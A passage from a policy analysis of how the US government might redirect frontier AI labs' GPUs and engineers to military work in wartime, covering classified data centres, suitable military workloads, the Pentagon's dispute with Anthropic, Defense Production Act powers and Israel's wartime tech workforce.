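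Taking GPUs from a lab would not have solved the problem quickly. Companies can't easily upgrade a commercial data centre for classified work, and an approved building can take the chips only if it has enough spare power and cooling. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips, which offered a partial workaround. The White House let the NSA keep using the model even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

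Companies are now building more classified capacity. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the big labs, plans to put its systems inside the sealed facilities where agencies handle classified intelligence, and the contractor Leidos will manage accreditation (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Constantin judges that clearance, not chips, is the constraint. Building a classified facility takes small companies and universities several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*. An AI lab has far more money, but it would need many of the same approvals.

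Amazon and Nvidia plan to install 100,000 GPUs for work at the secret level and above, the same number as in the imagined cluster. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this is part of a wider expansion in which AWS will add two million GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028. The government's share equals about a twentieth of that. Once the government's GPUs are running, they could meet the text and video needs of a war much larger than the one in Iran without using a lab's clusters. If a war starts before then, the government will have to choose between slowly converting a lab's clusters and loosening security.

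The US Army is also offering data-centre companies land, which they need. In March 2026 it provisionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies will pay for the centres and run them. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gives the 2027 fiscal year as the target for first operations at Fort Bliss and 2029 for Dugway. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army will get access to computing power in return for the land.

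In November, the Army offered developers 25-year leases on land at nine bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Developers must be able to power the base itself for 14 days if the public grid fails, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*.

These plans are good evidence that suitable sites are scarce, but weaker evidence of a shortage of sites for secret work. Civilian sites have become hard to find too. Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. The Army also gets its buildings without paying for them up front. A commercial data centre on a base would still need an approved network and cleared staff before it could handle secrets, though it would already have fences and guards. That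 protection may matter more than it used to. Nieberg notes that Iranian drones hit three AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

### Reaching ships, drones and soldiers

For an analyst at a desk, the distance to the data centre hardly matters, because a signal takes only about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Getting enough data through is harder. A thousand video feeds at 5 megabits a second each add up to 5 gigabits a second, which is easy for a fibre line but difficult for a ship that depends on satellites. Jim Nottingham argues in a FedScoop commentary, *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* (2026), that government computing has long assumed reliable connections and central machines. In a war, satellite links would be especially unreliable because the enemy would try to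 jam them.

Some decisions have to be made on board the vehicle, because a helicopter that relied on a distant data centre to avoid a power line might hit it before the response arrived. On 19 November 2026 a modified Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee avoided obstacles by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and took on a new task in mid-flight while a remote operator supervised, according to a company announcement in Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

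A diverted cluster can't supply the chips for drones. A data-centre GPU uses roughly a thousand watts and often needs liquid cooling, while a small drone may have a few dozen watts to spare for computing. A large ship could carry a rack or two. A cluster can still help drones by training a small model to imitate a large one at a single job, such as spotting armoured vehicles. The armed forces can then copy the small model onto thousands of drones. The clusters were designed for training, so commanders who mostly want better drones have a reason to leave some of them doing it.

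### Work that suits a training cluster

Searching for flaws in widely used software may be the military task best suited to a training cluster. Anyone can download much of that software, so AI agents can start before the building has any security approval. Each search is independent, and nobody needs an answer within seconds. The results are harder to handle, because a list of unfixed flaws is extremely sensitive. A government could send the findings to a small approved site and keep people at the cluster from reading them, but a spy who had got into the cluster could still steal them. Since cyber work could also use more compute than any other military task, it is the most plausible reason to take a whole training cluster.

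Analysing archives also suits a training cluster, because the work splits into large batches that can run day and night. Moving an archive to the cluster may take longer than analysing it. The Israeli military's 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers would take nearly 13 days to transfer over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Once the data was in place, the whole cluster could transcribe 200 million hours of recordings in two hours at the speed assumed earlier. A tenth of the cluster could do it in less than a day, so officials would have little reason to keep the whole cluster.

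Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new material, is the military task that makes most use of the fast network. An army might use captured manuals and radio traffic to teach a model the enemy's abbreviations. Until recently, models on classified networks could read secret data but could not be trained on it, according to The Decoder. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reports that the Pentagon has been planning to let companies train military versions of models on such data in accredited data centres. The captured text is usually tiny compared with a frontier model's training data, so a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs would normally be enough.

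Some clusters are much better suited to simulation than others. Most GPUs can run thousands of simulated drone flights side by side. But older scientific codes, such as those for airflow or nuclear explosions, usually use double precision, which keeps about 16 digits for every number, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models work with much less precise numbers, so chip designers have given chip space to faster AI arithmetic rather than double precision. An Nvidia H100 can do about 34 trillion double-precision operations a second, while each GPU in the newer GB300 can do little more than one trillion. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no dedicated double-precision hardware.

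Software can emulate double precision for some calculations, but programmers would first have to adapt the old codes, many of which don't run on GPUs. A government that wanted such simulations should therefore ask for H100s or H200s rather than the newest chips. That would also suit the labs, which usually want the newest chips most for training.

### Stopping for a month or for a year

A lab could get its cluster back within days if the armed forces used it only for unclassified work. Meta needs up to 10 minutes to fully restart a run on 100,000 GPUs, although engineers would want to test the hardware first. In an earlier run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to only seven servers, and some of those investigations took several days. Secret work would slow the return, because security staff would probably destroy any drives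 that had held secret files and might not let the servers leave an accredited building.

If a training run stops for a month, the lab loses a month and whatever it pays for the chips in the meantime. Renting 100,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each comes to about $220 million for the month. The saved model doesn't deteriorate. Researchers with other machines can go on experimenting, and they may find improvements to use when the run resumes. If the whole lab fell a month behind, its models' time horizons would be about 18% shorter than otherwise, at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

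The armed forces may not need to stop the run. Meta's newer software lets the other copies of a model keep training when one drops out. Suppose a run has 16 copies and should last 60 days. If the government takes the roughly 6,000 GPUs used for one copy, and engineers divide its remaining data among the other 15, the run takes 64 days. A lab facing a modest request would be wise to offer those GPUs before anyone proposes taking over the building.

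Stopping a research programme for a year does much more harm. The saved run would probably be worthless by then, because the lab would do better to start again with newer methods, which it would still have to find. If a year of experiments normally lets a lab train an equally good model with a third of the compute, a lab that missed that year would need three times as many chips to match a rival that kept working. At METR's pace, a year's delay would leave its models with time horizons 90% shorter than otherwise.

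The loss would be smaller if other labs kept making discoveries that this lab could copy, and larger if its researchers left. A government could limit the harm by borrowing each lab's cluster in turn for a month or two, instead of one lab's for a year. Secret work makes that difficult because every new building would need its own approval. Officials who had spent six months getting one cluster approved would want to keep it, even if using a different one would now do less harm to research.

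## Contracts and legal powers for redirecting lab computing

A government that wants a lab's chips for military work can pay for them or compel the company to provide them. So far the Pentagon has paid for access to finished models, sometimes with engineers to install and adapt them. No public account of its agreements with the leading labs mentions a fixed number of GPUs reserved for the armed forces. If commanders suddenly needed 100,000 GPUs, those agreements would not entitle them to any particular machine, so officials would have to negotiate, threaten or use the law.

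### What the labs have agreed to supply

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules prohibited using its models for "military and warfare" purposes. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. The change let OpenAI compete for military business, though it did not directly give the armed forces anything.

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Amazon and Palantir, the software company behind Maven, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on a network approved for secret data. Claude ran in Amazon's approved data centres, and Palantir's software connected it to the agencies' records. A month later OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of drones and air-defence systems, agreed to adapt OpenAI's models to help operators detect and respond to attacking drones. That work needed engineers, because the companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone threats,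 but it probably needed few GPUs.

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The money was for AI agents for a variety of military tasks, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). xAI also offered government customers custom models and engineers with security clearances. A lab that spent the full $200 million renting H100s at $3 an hour would get about 7,600 of them for a year, less than half a percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

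In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026 and that all three models may handle sensitive unclassified data. Much of the work is routine, such as planning documents and travel forms. If each of the 3 million people used 20,000 tokens a day, about 100 GB300s could handle the average load at the speed assumed earlier.

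The labs made broader agreements for classified work in 2026. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by late February. OpenAI announced an agreement at the end of that month and said it would run its models in the cloud and keep engineers with security clearances involved. Google followed in April. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think these deals give the Pentagon more say over how it uses the models, but point out that it still mostly rents access to them.

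| Agreement | Model access | Engineers | Reserved GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon, 2024 | Yes, for secret data | Some | None announced |
| OpenAI and Anduril, 2024 | Yes, in adapted form | Yes | None announced |
| Four contracts of up to $200 million, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| GenAI.mil, from December 2025 | Yes, for unclassified data | Few | None announced |
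| Classified agreements, 2026 | Yes | Some | None announced |

A lab can provide model access without harming research more easily than it can spare engineers or reserve GPUs, because it can choose which chips to use. Reserving GPUs would take the most computing power from research, because the lab would lose the whole block even when the armed forces weren't using it. If military demand peaked at ten times its average, a reserve large enough for the peak would be 90% idle on average. A contract could avoid most of this waste by letting the lab run experiments on the reserve until the armed forces needed it.

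### Anthropic's refusal

In its contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, which would have removed both limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that a single private company should not set the rules for the American military.

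Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to agree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials at the meeting threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of others. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that the administration then apparently dropped the threat to use the Act and chose the supply-chain designation, with a six-month transition.

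Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at 2 September.

The armed forces kept using Claude in the Iran war, which had begun the day after Hegseth's ultimatum expired. In late October, after the removal deadline had passed, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite press reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but struggling to remove Claude from important systems. Some of this difficulty would arise with any supplier, since staff have to test and get used to each new model.

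Two courts have reached different conclusions about the designations, partly because the cases involve different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, with one judge dissenting, upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

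On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

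The dispute shows that a lab can refuse a demand even when the armed forces depend on its model. Anthropic's lost contract was worth at most about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon could turn to rival labs, so it could punish Anthropic for refusing instead of forcing it to comply. The Pentagon would have much less reason to drop a lab in a war that required several labs' computing power at once.

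The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about how the military could use Claude, so it is only weak evidence about how a demand for GPUs would play out. A company that objects to autonomous weapons might gladly run more logistics work. Excluding Anthropic reduced the military's use of the company's chips, because each request that moved to Grok or ChatGPT freed capacity on Claude's servers for other users.

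The ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic was a much more dangerous measure for the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute, are all defence contractors. If the government had enforced the ban against all their dealings with Anthropic, the company could have lost most of its chips without any order about chips. This did not happen, and SpaceX, another defence contractor, even rented it the Colossus 1 data centre in May. But a cloud company with billions of dollars in government work has more to lose from exclusion than Anthropic did, and might hand over GPUs to avoid it.

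### How the Defense Production Act works

Under the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon can give a purchase order a priority rating. The supplier must normally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones. There are now two ratings, DO and the higher DX, which officials reserve for a few programmes. A company with a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. A lab with a rated order for model access could therefore demand priority from its cloud provider, and the provider could demand it from a maker of networking equipment.

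Suppliers must reschedule unrated orders only if they can't otherwise deliver the rated one on time. If a cloud provider expects a large delivery of new chips before the deadline, it can use those instead of taking capacity from existing customers, although customers waiting for the new chips would have to wait longer.

Allocation goes further by letting the president decide how much of a material, service or facility each use gets, as the government did with copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, relies on research by James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, who found that presidents have barely used this power since then. An allocation order for AI could affect every lab at once, for example by barring companies from using more than 70% of their GPUs for unrated work.

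Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using the priority and allocation powers in general. The statute requires it only for controlling civilian distribution, and the Pentagon routinely gives ordinary orders priority ratings without it.

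Companies can also make voluntary agreements with the government, which give them some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Cloud companies could use one to settle in advance how many GPUs each would supply in a crisis. Shipping companies already promise cargo space to the armed forces this way. Before officials can set up such an agreement, the president has to find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made that finding in a memorandum to Hegseth on 11 June 2026. That finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so a computing agreement would probably need a new one.

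The government pays for what it orders, and a supplier may not charge it more than it charges other customers for comparable work. But the Act provides no compensation for customers whose orders are displaced, and it protects a supplier from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply. A 1923 Supreme Court decision suggests that those customers could not recover their losses from the government either. In 1918 the government had requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and a customer, Omnia Commercial, lost a contract to buy steel cheaply. The Court decided that the government owed Omnia nothing. A lab whose rented GPUs went to the army would presumably stop paying rent on them but might have to bear the cost of the lost research.

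Deliberately disobeying the Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An AI company could easily pay the fine, but the person who signs the refusal could go to prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the government's order, which a judge can do within days.

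The Act does not let the government take ownership of a data centre. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply articles or materials to the armed forces, but a court might well decide that a model's answers don't count as articles or materials. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without relying on any such law, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

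### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act's main powers were in force on 5 December 2026 but were due to expire six days later. They had lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A clause printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law containing the clause took effect in early September.

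Congress will probably extend the Act again, possibly in this year's defence bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine that bill with a measure to keep the government open. The same negotiations included a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran, which Trump might not accept. The dispute over Iran could therefore interrupt powers that the government would want in a later war.

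A lapse would inconvenience the government but need not stop it. The longest recent one ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the whole Gulf War without the Act's main powers. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an order that based priority ratings on other laws, including the Selective Service Act. Those laws mostly concern goods for the armed forces, so they would support an order for missiles better than one for cloud computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the rules on voluntary agreements and on protecting suppliers from damages as permanent.

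A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The new condition would hardly restrain a president in a major war, who could declare an emergency the same day. It would matter more in a contract dispute like the one with Anthropic.

### Whether computing time and retraining count

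The government can very likely place rated orders, which take priority over other orders, for cloud time. Rozenshtein reports that agencies regularly place them for software and IT services, and he considers their right to priority for an existing product well established. If Amazon already rents GPUs by the hour, the Pentagon can ask to be served first. The Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate facilities, which include almost all buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes.

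The government has a weaker case for compelling a company to supply something it does not sell. The regulation lets a supplier refuse an order for a service it does not perform, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override at least some refusals. If a company such as Meta had rented no GPUs to outsiders, it could say that it uses them to choose posts and advertisements and does not sell GPU time. A lab that sells answers from a model could similarly say that it does not sell direct control of its cluster. Musk's company would find this argument harder to make after renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

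The government can therefore use an ordinary rated order most easily on cloud companies, whose biggest customers include the frontier labs. Taking Meta's advertising chips for military use would harm research less, but it might require an allocation order or a special instruction from the Commerce Department. Officials in a hurry might prefer the order that is easiest to defend in court, even if it takes more computing from research.

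Lawyers disagree much more about whether the government can make a lab change its terms of use. The government could argue that Claude without contractual limits is the same product on different terms, and that the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The regulation normally lets a supplier refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thinks neither side has an overwhelming case. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

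Forcing a lab to retrain a model would be harder still, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker notes that some federal agencies believe they can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily supply, but he argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. Courts have also become sceptical of presidents claiming very broad powers under vague laws. The government's best reply is that the Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item, and a frontier model may be one.

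Joel Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said that either demand on Anthropic would be "without precedent". Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, call the threat probably the most expansive attempt to regulate AI in American history. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had not granted that power. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant powers to compel. But a lab could argue that training a model is a form of speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

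Even a successful order to retrain a model would take little compute from frontier research, because fine-tuning would normally be enough to remove the model's refusals. But the employees who know how to do the fine-tuning might be the lab's most reluctant, and a model they retrained badly could be dangerous to use.

The definition of services could also help a president who wanted to protect frontier training. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for the next model, the lab could treat the training run and the necessary experiments as rated work. Ordinary customers could not displace that work, and the lab could use the rating to get chips and networking equipment sooner. With a DX rating, the project would take priority over a commander's DO-rated request for more image analysis. A willing lab would have no reason to dispute the order, so using the Act to protect research might be legally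 simpler than using it to force a change in a model.

### A rated order for a fifth of the GPUs

Suppose a cloud provider has 500,000 GPUs and rents half of them to one AI lab. The Pentagon then sends the provider a DO-rated order for 100,000 GPUs, starting in 30 days. For simplicity, assume that all the GPUs are the same type, the provider has no other rated orders, and no new chips will arrive in time.

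| Present use | GPUs | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Spares for repairs and busy periods | 25,000 | None |
| Cheap rentals that the provider can interrupt | 50,000 | Very weak |
| Rentals by the hour | 75,000 | Weak |
| The provider's own products | 100,000 | None to outside renters |
| The lab's service to its customers | 125,000 | Contract for several years |
| The lab's experiments | 110,000 | Contract for several years |
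| The lab's final training run | 15,000 | Contract for several years |

The provider must make room for the rated order, but the regulation does not specify which unrated customers must lose capacity. The provider would probably start with the GPUs it could reassign while breaking the fewest promises. It could use 10,000 of its spare GPUs, all 50,000 interruptible ones and 40,000 of those it rents by the hour. The lab would then lose nothing. Small companies and university researchers would suffer most, since they often rent by the hour.

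The provider might instead cut everyone's share by a fifth, and the lab would lose 50,000 GPUs. The lab could take all of them from experiments, leaving 45% fewer GPUs for that work, or take some from the GPUs that serve its customers. The final training run could continue in either case. If the lab had no other GPUs and its compute was quadrupling each year, losing a fifth would set it back about two months.

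A provider that competed with the lab would be tempted to protect its own products. If it took all 100,000 GPUs from the lab, the remaining 150,000 would cover the lab's customers and the final training run, leaving 10,000 for experiments. That would be a 91% cut in experiments, and the general setback would be about four and a half months. The lab could sue, arguing that the order had not required the provider to choose its GPUs. The provider would reply that the Act protects it from liability for damages resulting directly or indirectly from complying. A lab would do well to settle this in its contract, for example by requiring the provider to share any such loss equally among its customers.

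None of these choices requires the provider to stop the final training run. If the provider could use all its spare GPUs, the Pentagon would have to order more than half the fleet before the provider had to take any from the lab, and 97% before it had to stop the final run. But if the Pentagon specified 100,000 GPUs in one place on the fastest network, the lab's training cluster might be the only match. Most military work runs on groups of a few dozen to a few hundred GPUs, so the lab could fairly ask why the Pentagon needed so many together.

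Military projects with a DX rating would keep their GPUs, and earlier DO-rated orders would normally stay ahead of the new one. If every agency started rating its computing orders, ratings would lose much of their value, as they did for the Manhattan Project's suppliers in 1943. Officials would then have to rank military users against each other, and unrated frontier training would come last.

### Export controls and informal pressure

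The US government can also make a company change its plans without an order under the Defense Production Act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though a presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework and said it did not require licenses.

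Neither action gave the armed forces any GPUs, but withdrawing a popular model frees the chips that served it for other work and costs the lab revenue every day. An official who could threaten this might get an offer of 20,000 GPUs in a telephone call. Baker observes that a power the government might have can be enough to get what it wants through consultation. In a related court argument, Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

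Informal pressure is fast and lets a lab choose the chips it can most easily spare. But without a rated order, the company has less protection if other customers sue it, and its competitors may not have to make the same sacrifice. Cloud providers might therefore prefer a formal order once the amounts of computing became large, because they could then tell customers they had no choice.

Anthropic's experience also shows the limits of pressure. Neither the threat of the Defense Production Act in February nor the later designation changed the company's answer, but Anthropic did withdraw the two models in June. This may be because the Commerce Department had a power it could use at once, while the Pentagon had an uncertain legal case and wanted Anthropic to give up a principle.

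### China's mobilisation law

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state broader powers than the US Defense Production Act. Once the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order, authorities can requisition civilian equipment and facilities if state reserves are not enough, and companies and individuals must comply. The state must return what it can after use and pay compensation for losses. Chinese officials could probably take over a data centre directly, whereas American officials would normally order computing time from the company that ran it.

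The practical difference between the United States and China is probably smaller than their laws suggest. The Chinese government already has great influence over its technology companies, and they would be unlikely to refuse a wartime request or challenge it in court. An American company might delay an order for a few days or weeks. But Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, so a request for 100,000 GPUs would take a much larger share of their research computing.

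## What mobilisation does to engineers

An army can take engineers as well as chips, but engineers can resign, emigrate or come back exhausted. The best recent example is Israel, which called up hundreds of thousands of reservists after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Many came from the technology sector, which employed about 390,000 people and produced a fifth of the country's output. Few of these reservists worked on frontier AI, but their firms depended on their skills much as an AI lab depends on its researchers.

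### How many engineers left, and for how long

Reserve duty kept about 28,000 technology employees in Israel, 7% of the sector, away from work in the last quarter of 2023, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech* (2024), which uses official survey data. In a normal quarter, the number is a few hundred. R&D staff made up 60% of the absentees but 49% of the sector's employees, so almost one in ten R&D staff were absent. By January and February 2024, the number of absentees had fallen below 12,000, or about 3% of the sector.

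Officials and newspapers often give a much higher share. Dror Bin, who runs the Authority, said the army had called up 15% to 20% of technology employees, according to Arab News' *Battered by Gaza war, Israel’s tech sector in recovery mode* (2026). Calcalist's *High-tech workers comprise 20% of IDF reserves* cites a Finance Ministry report to support an estimate of at least 15%. But the ministry found that technology workers made up 20% of 148,000 reservists in December 2023, which is just under 30,000 people, or less than 8% of the sector. Bin may have counted everyone who served at some point, whereas the official survey counts people absent at a given time. The lower figure is the better guide to how much work firms lost.

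The first call-up was the largest, but others followed. The Bank of Israel's *The Labor Market* shows the number of employed reservists on duty falling for most of 2024, then rising when fighting intensified in the north. The government approved keeping 40,000 reservists on duty at any one time in 2026, according to Globes' *Young reservists in no rush to find civilian jobs*. The war with Iran then raised the number to a peak of about 145,000, Ynet reports. The army still had about 60,000 on duty in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The real price of reserve duty is deeply worrying*.

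| Period | Reservists on duty | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 147,000 | People with civilian jobs |
| January to March 2024 | 75,000 | People with civilian jobs |
| July to September 2024 | 33,000 | People with civilian jobs |
| October to December 2024 | 59,000 | People with civilian jobs |
| Height of the Iran war, 2026 | 145,000 | All reservists |
| November 2026 | 60,000 | All reservists |

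Many reservists served repeatedly. *The Arrangements for the Payment of Compensation for Reserve Service* (2025), by Israel's State Comptroller, found that about 318,000 people served in the first ten months, for an average of 110 days. Reservists averaged 94 days in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to military data reported by Israel National News. A fifth of reservists have served more than 300 days since October 2023, Cohen reports in the newspaper Davar. These figures cover all reservists, and no comparable averages are available for engineers. Information and communications firms had an average of 2.4% of their staff away on reserve duty in 2024, nearly twice the rate for the whole economy.

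### Absence, investment and cancelled flights

Within weeks of the attack, the Israel Innovation Authority (2023) and the Start-Up Nation Policy Institute, a research group, found that call-ups had disrupted operations at 70% of technology firms. Small start-ups suffered most, according to The Times of Israel's *Small startups hurt most by wartime challenges*, because they struggled with both absent staff and funding. Airlines were also cancelling flights, so it is hard to tell which problem did the most damage.

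The Israel Innovation Authority's *Hi-tech Companies’ Status Survey* (2025) covered 664 firms in November 2024. Among firms where a large share of employees or their spouses had served, 58% said that long reserve duty had a significant effect on them, compared with 17% of firms with a small share. Cancelled flights and nervous investors affected both groups, so the gap probably reflects absence. The comparison is imperfect because one absent founder is a large share of a five-person firm, and firms that small are fragile anyway.

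About a third of the firms said the war's main effect on their plans was delayed development or missed deadlines. But when the Authority asked about their biggest challenge of 2024, 43% named funding and almost 30% named problems caused by the war, including reserve duty. Cancelled flights made business much harder for 74% of firms, a serious problem because the industry sells mostly abroad.

Much of the funding problem began before the war. Israeli start-ups raised 54% less in 2023 than in 2022, while start-ups in Berlin and Stockholm raised 65% and 67% less. IATI and RISE Israel's *High-Tech in a Year of War* (2024) reports that total investment fell only 6% in the first year of the war, from $9.4 billion the year before to $8.8 billion. However, the ten largest investments made up 40% of the total, up from 21% a year earlier, so all other firms together raised about 29% less. This helps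 to explain why so many of them complained about funding.

The Iran war disrupted work even more widely. In the Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026), carried out in March, 48% of firms said more than a quarter of their staff were absent, and 42% reported significant delays to development or product launches. Reserve duty can explain only some of the absences. If technology workers were again a fifth of the 145,000 people mobilised, about 29,000 were on duty, or 7% of the sector. Closed schools and security restrictions probably kept many more at home. An American lab might lose few people this way unless the enemy could threaten the cities where its staff live.

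Emigration rose too, but most of the increase came before the war. In July and August 2022, an average of 610 technology employees a month left Israel for the long term, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026). The average rose to 867 in the same months of 2023, after the government announced an overhaul of the courts, and to 944 in 2024. Departures also spiked to 1,207 in October 2023.

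The Israel Innovation Authority's *2025 High-Tech Employment* (2025) estimated that 8,300 technology employees, about 2% of the sector, left Israel for the long term between October 2023 and July 2024. It assumed that 11% of people who went abroad for three months would stay away for most of a year. The actual share for 2024 was about 8%, which would lower the estimate to roughly 6,000.

### Why the sector held up

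Israel's technology exports grew throughout the war, from $72.8 billion in 2022 to $77.8 billion in 2024 and $84.9 billion in 2025. In 2025 the sector's output rose 8.2% after inflation, and investment in its companies rose 30%. The Israel Innovation Authority calculates that output was still NIS 19 billion, about 5%, below its long-term trend. But it also estimates that a stronger shekel reduced the value of output by NIS 21 billion that year, which could explain the whole gap. Any lasting damage from engineers' absence was too small to show in these totals.

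Foreign customers were probably the main reason. Exports make up 79% of the sector's output, and an American bank that needed Israeli security software in September 2023 still needed it in November. Many firms could also shift work to staff abroad. Israeli technology companies employ about 440,000 people in other countries, more than the sector employs at home. In 2024, private Israeli technology companies hired about 4,500 R&D staff abroad.

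Foreign parent companies and defence contracts added stability. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance* reports that multinationals account for 33% of the sector's employment and the defence industry for 12%. Rafael, a state-owned weapons maker, had 32% more revenue in the first nine months of the war than in the previous nine.

The army also let people return to their jobs quickly and work between tours. Oren Dagan, the marketing chief of the start-up RiseUp, served continuously for a month as an air force officer, then moved to shifts of three or four days a week and spent the rest of the week at his job (Calcalist, *How Israeli high-tech companies are adapting to IDF reserve duty demands*). Software suits this arrangement better than most industries because staff can do much of the work remotely.

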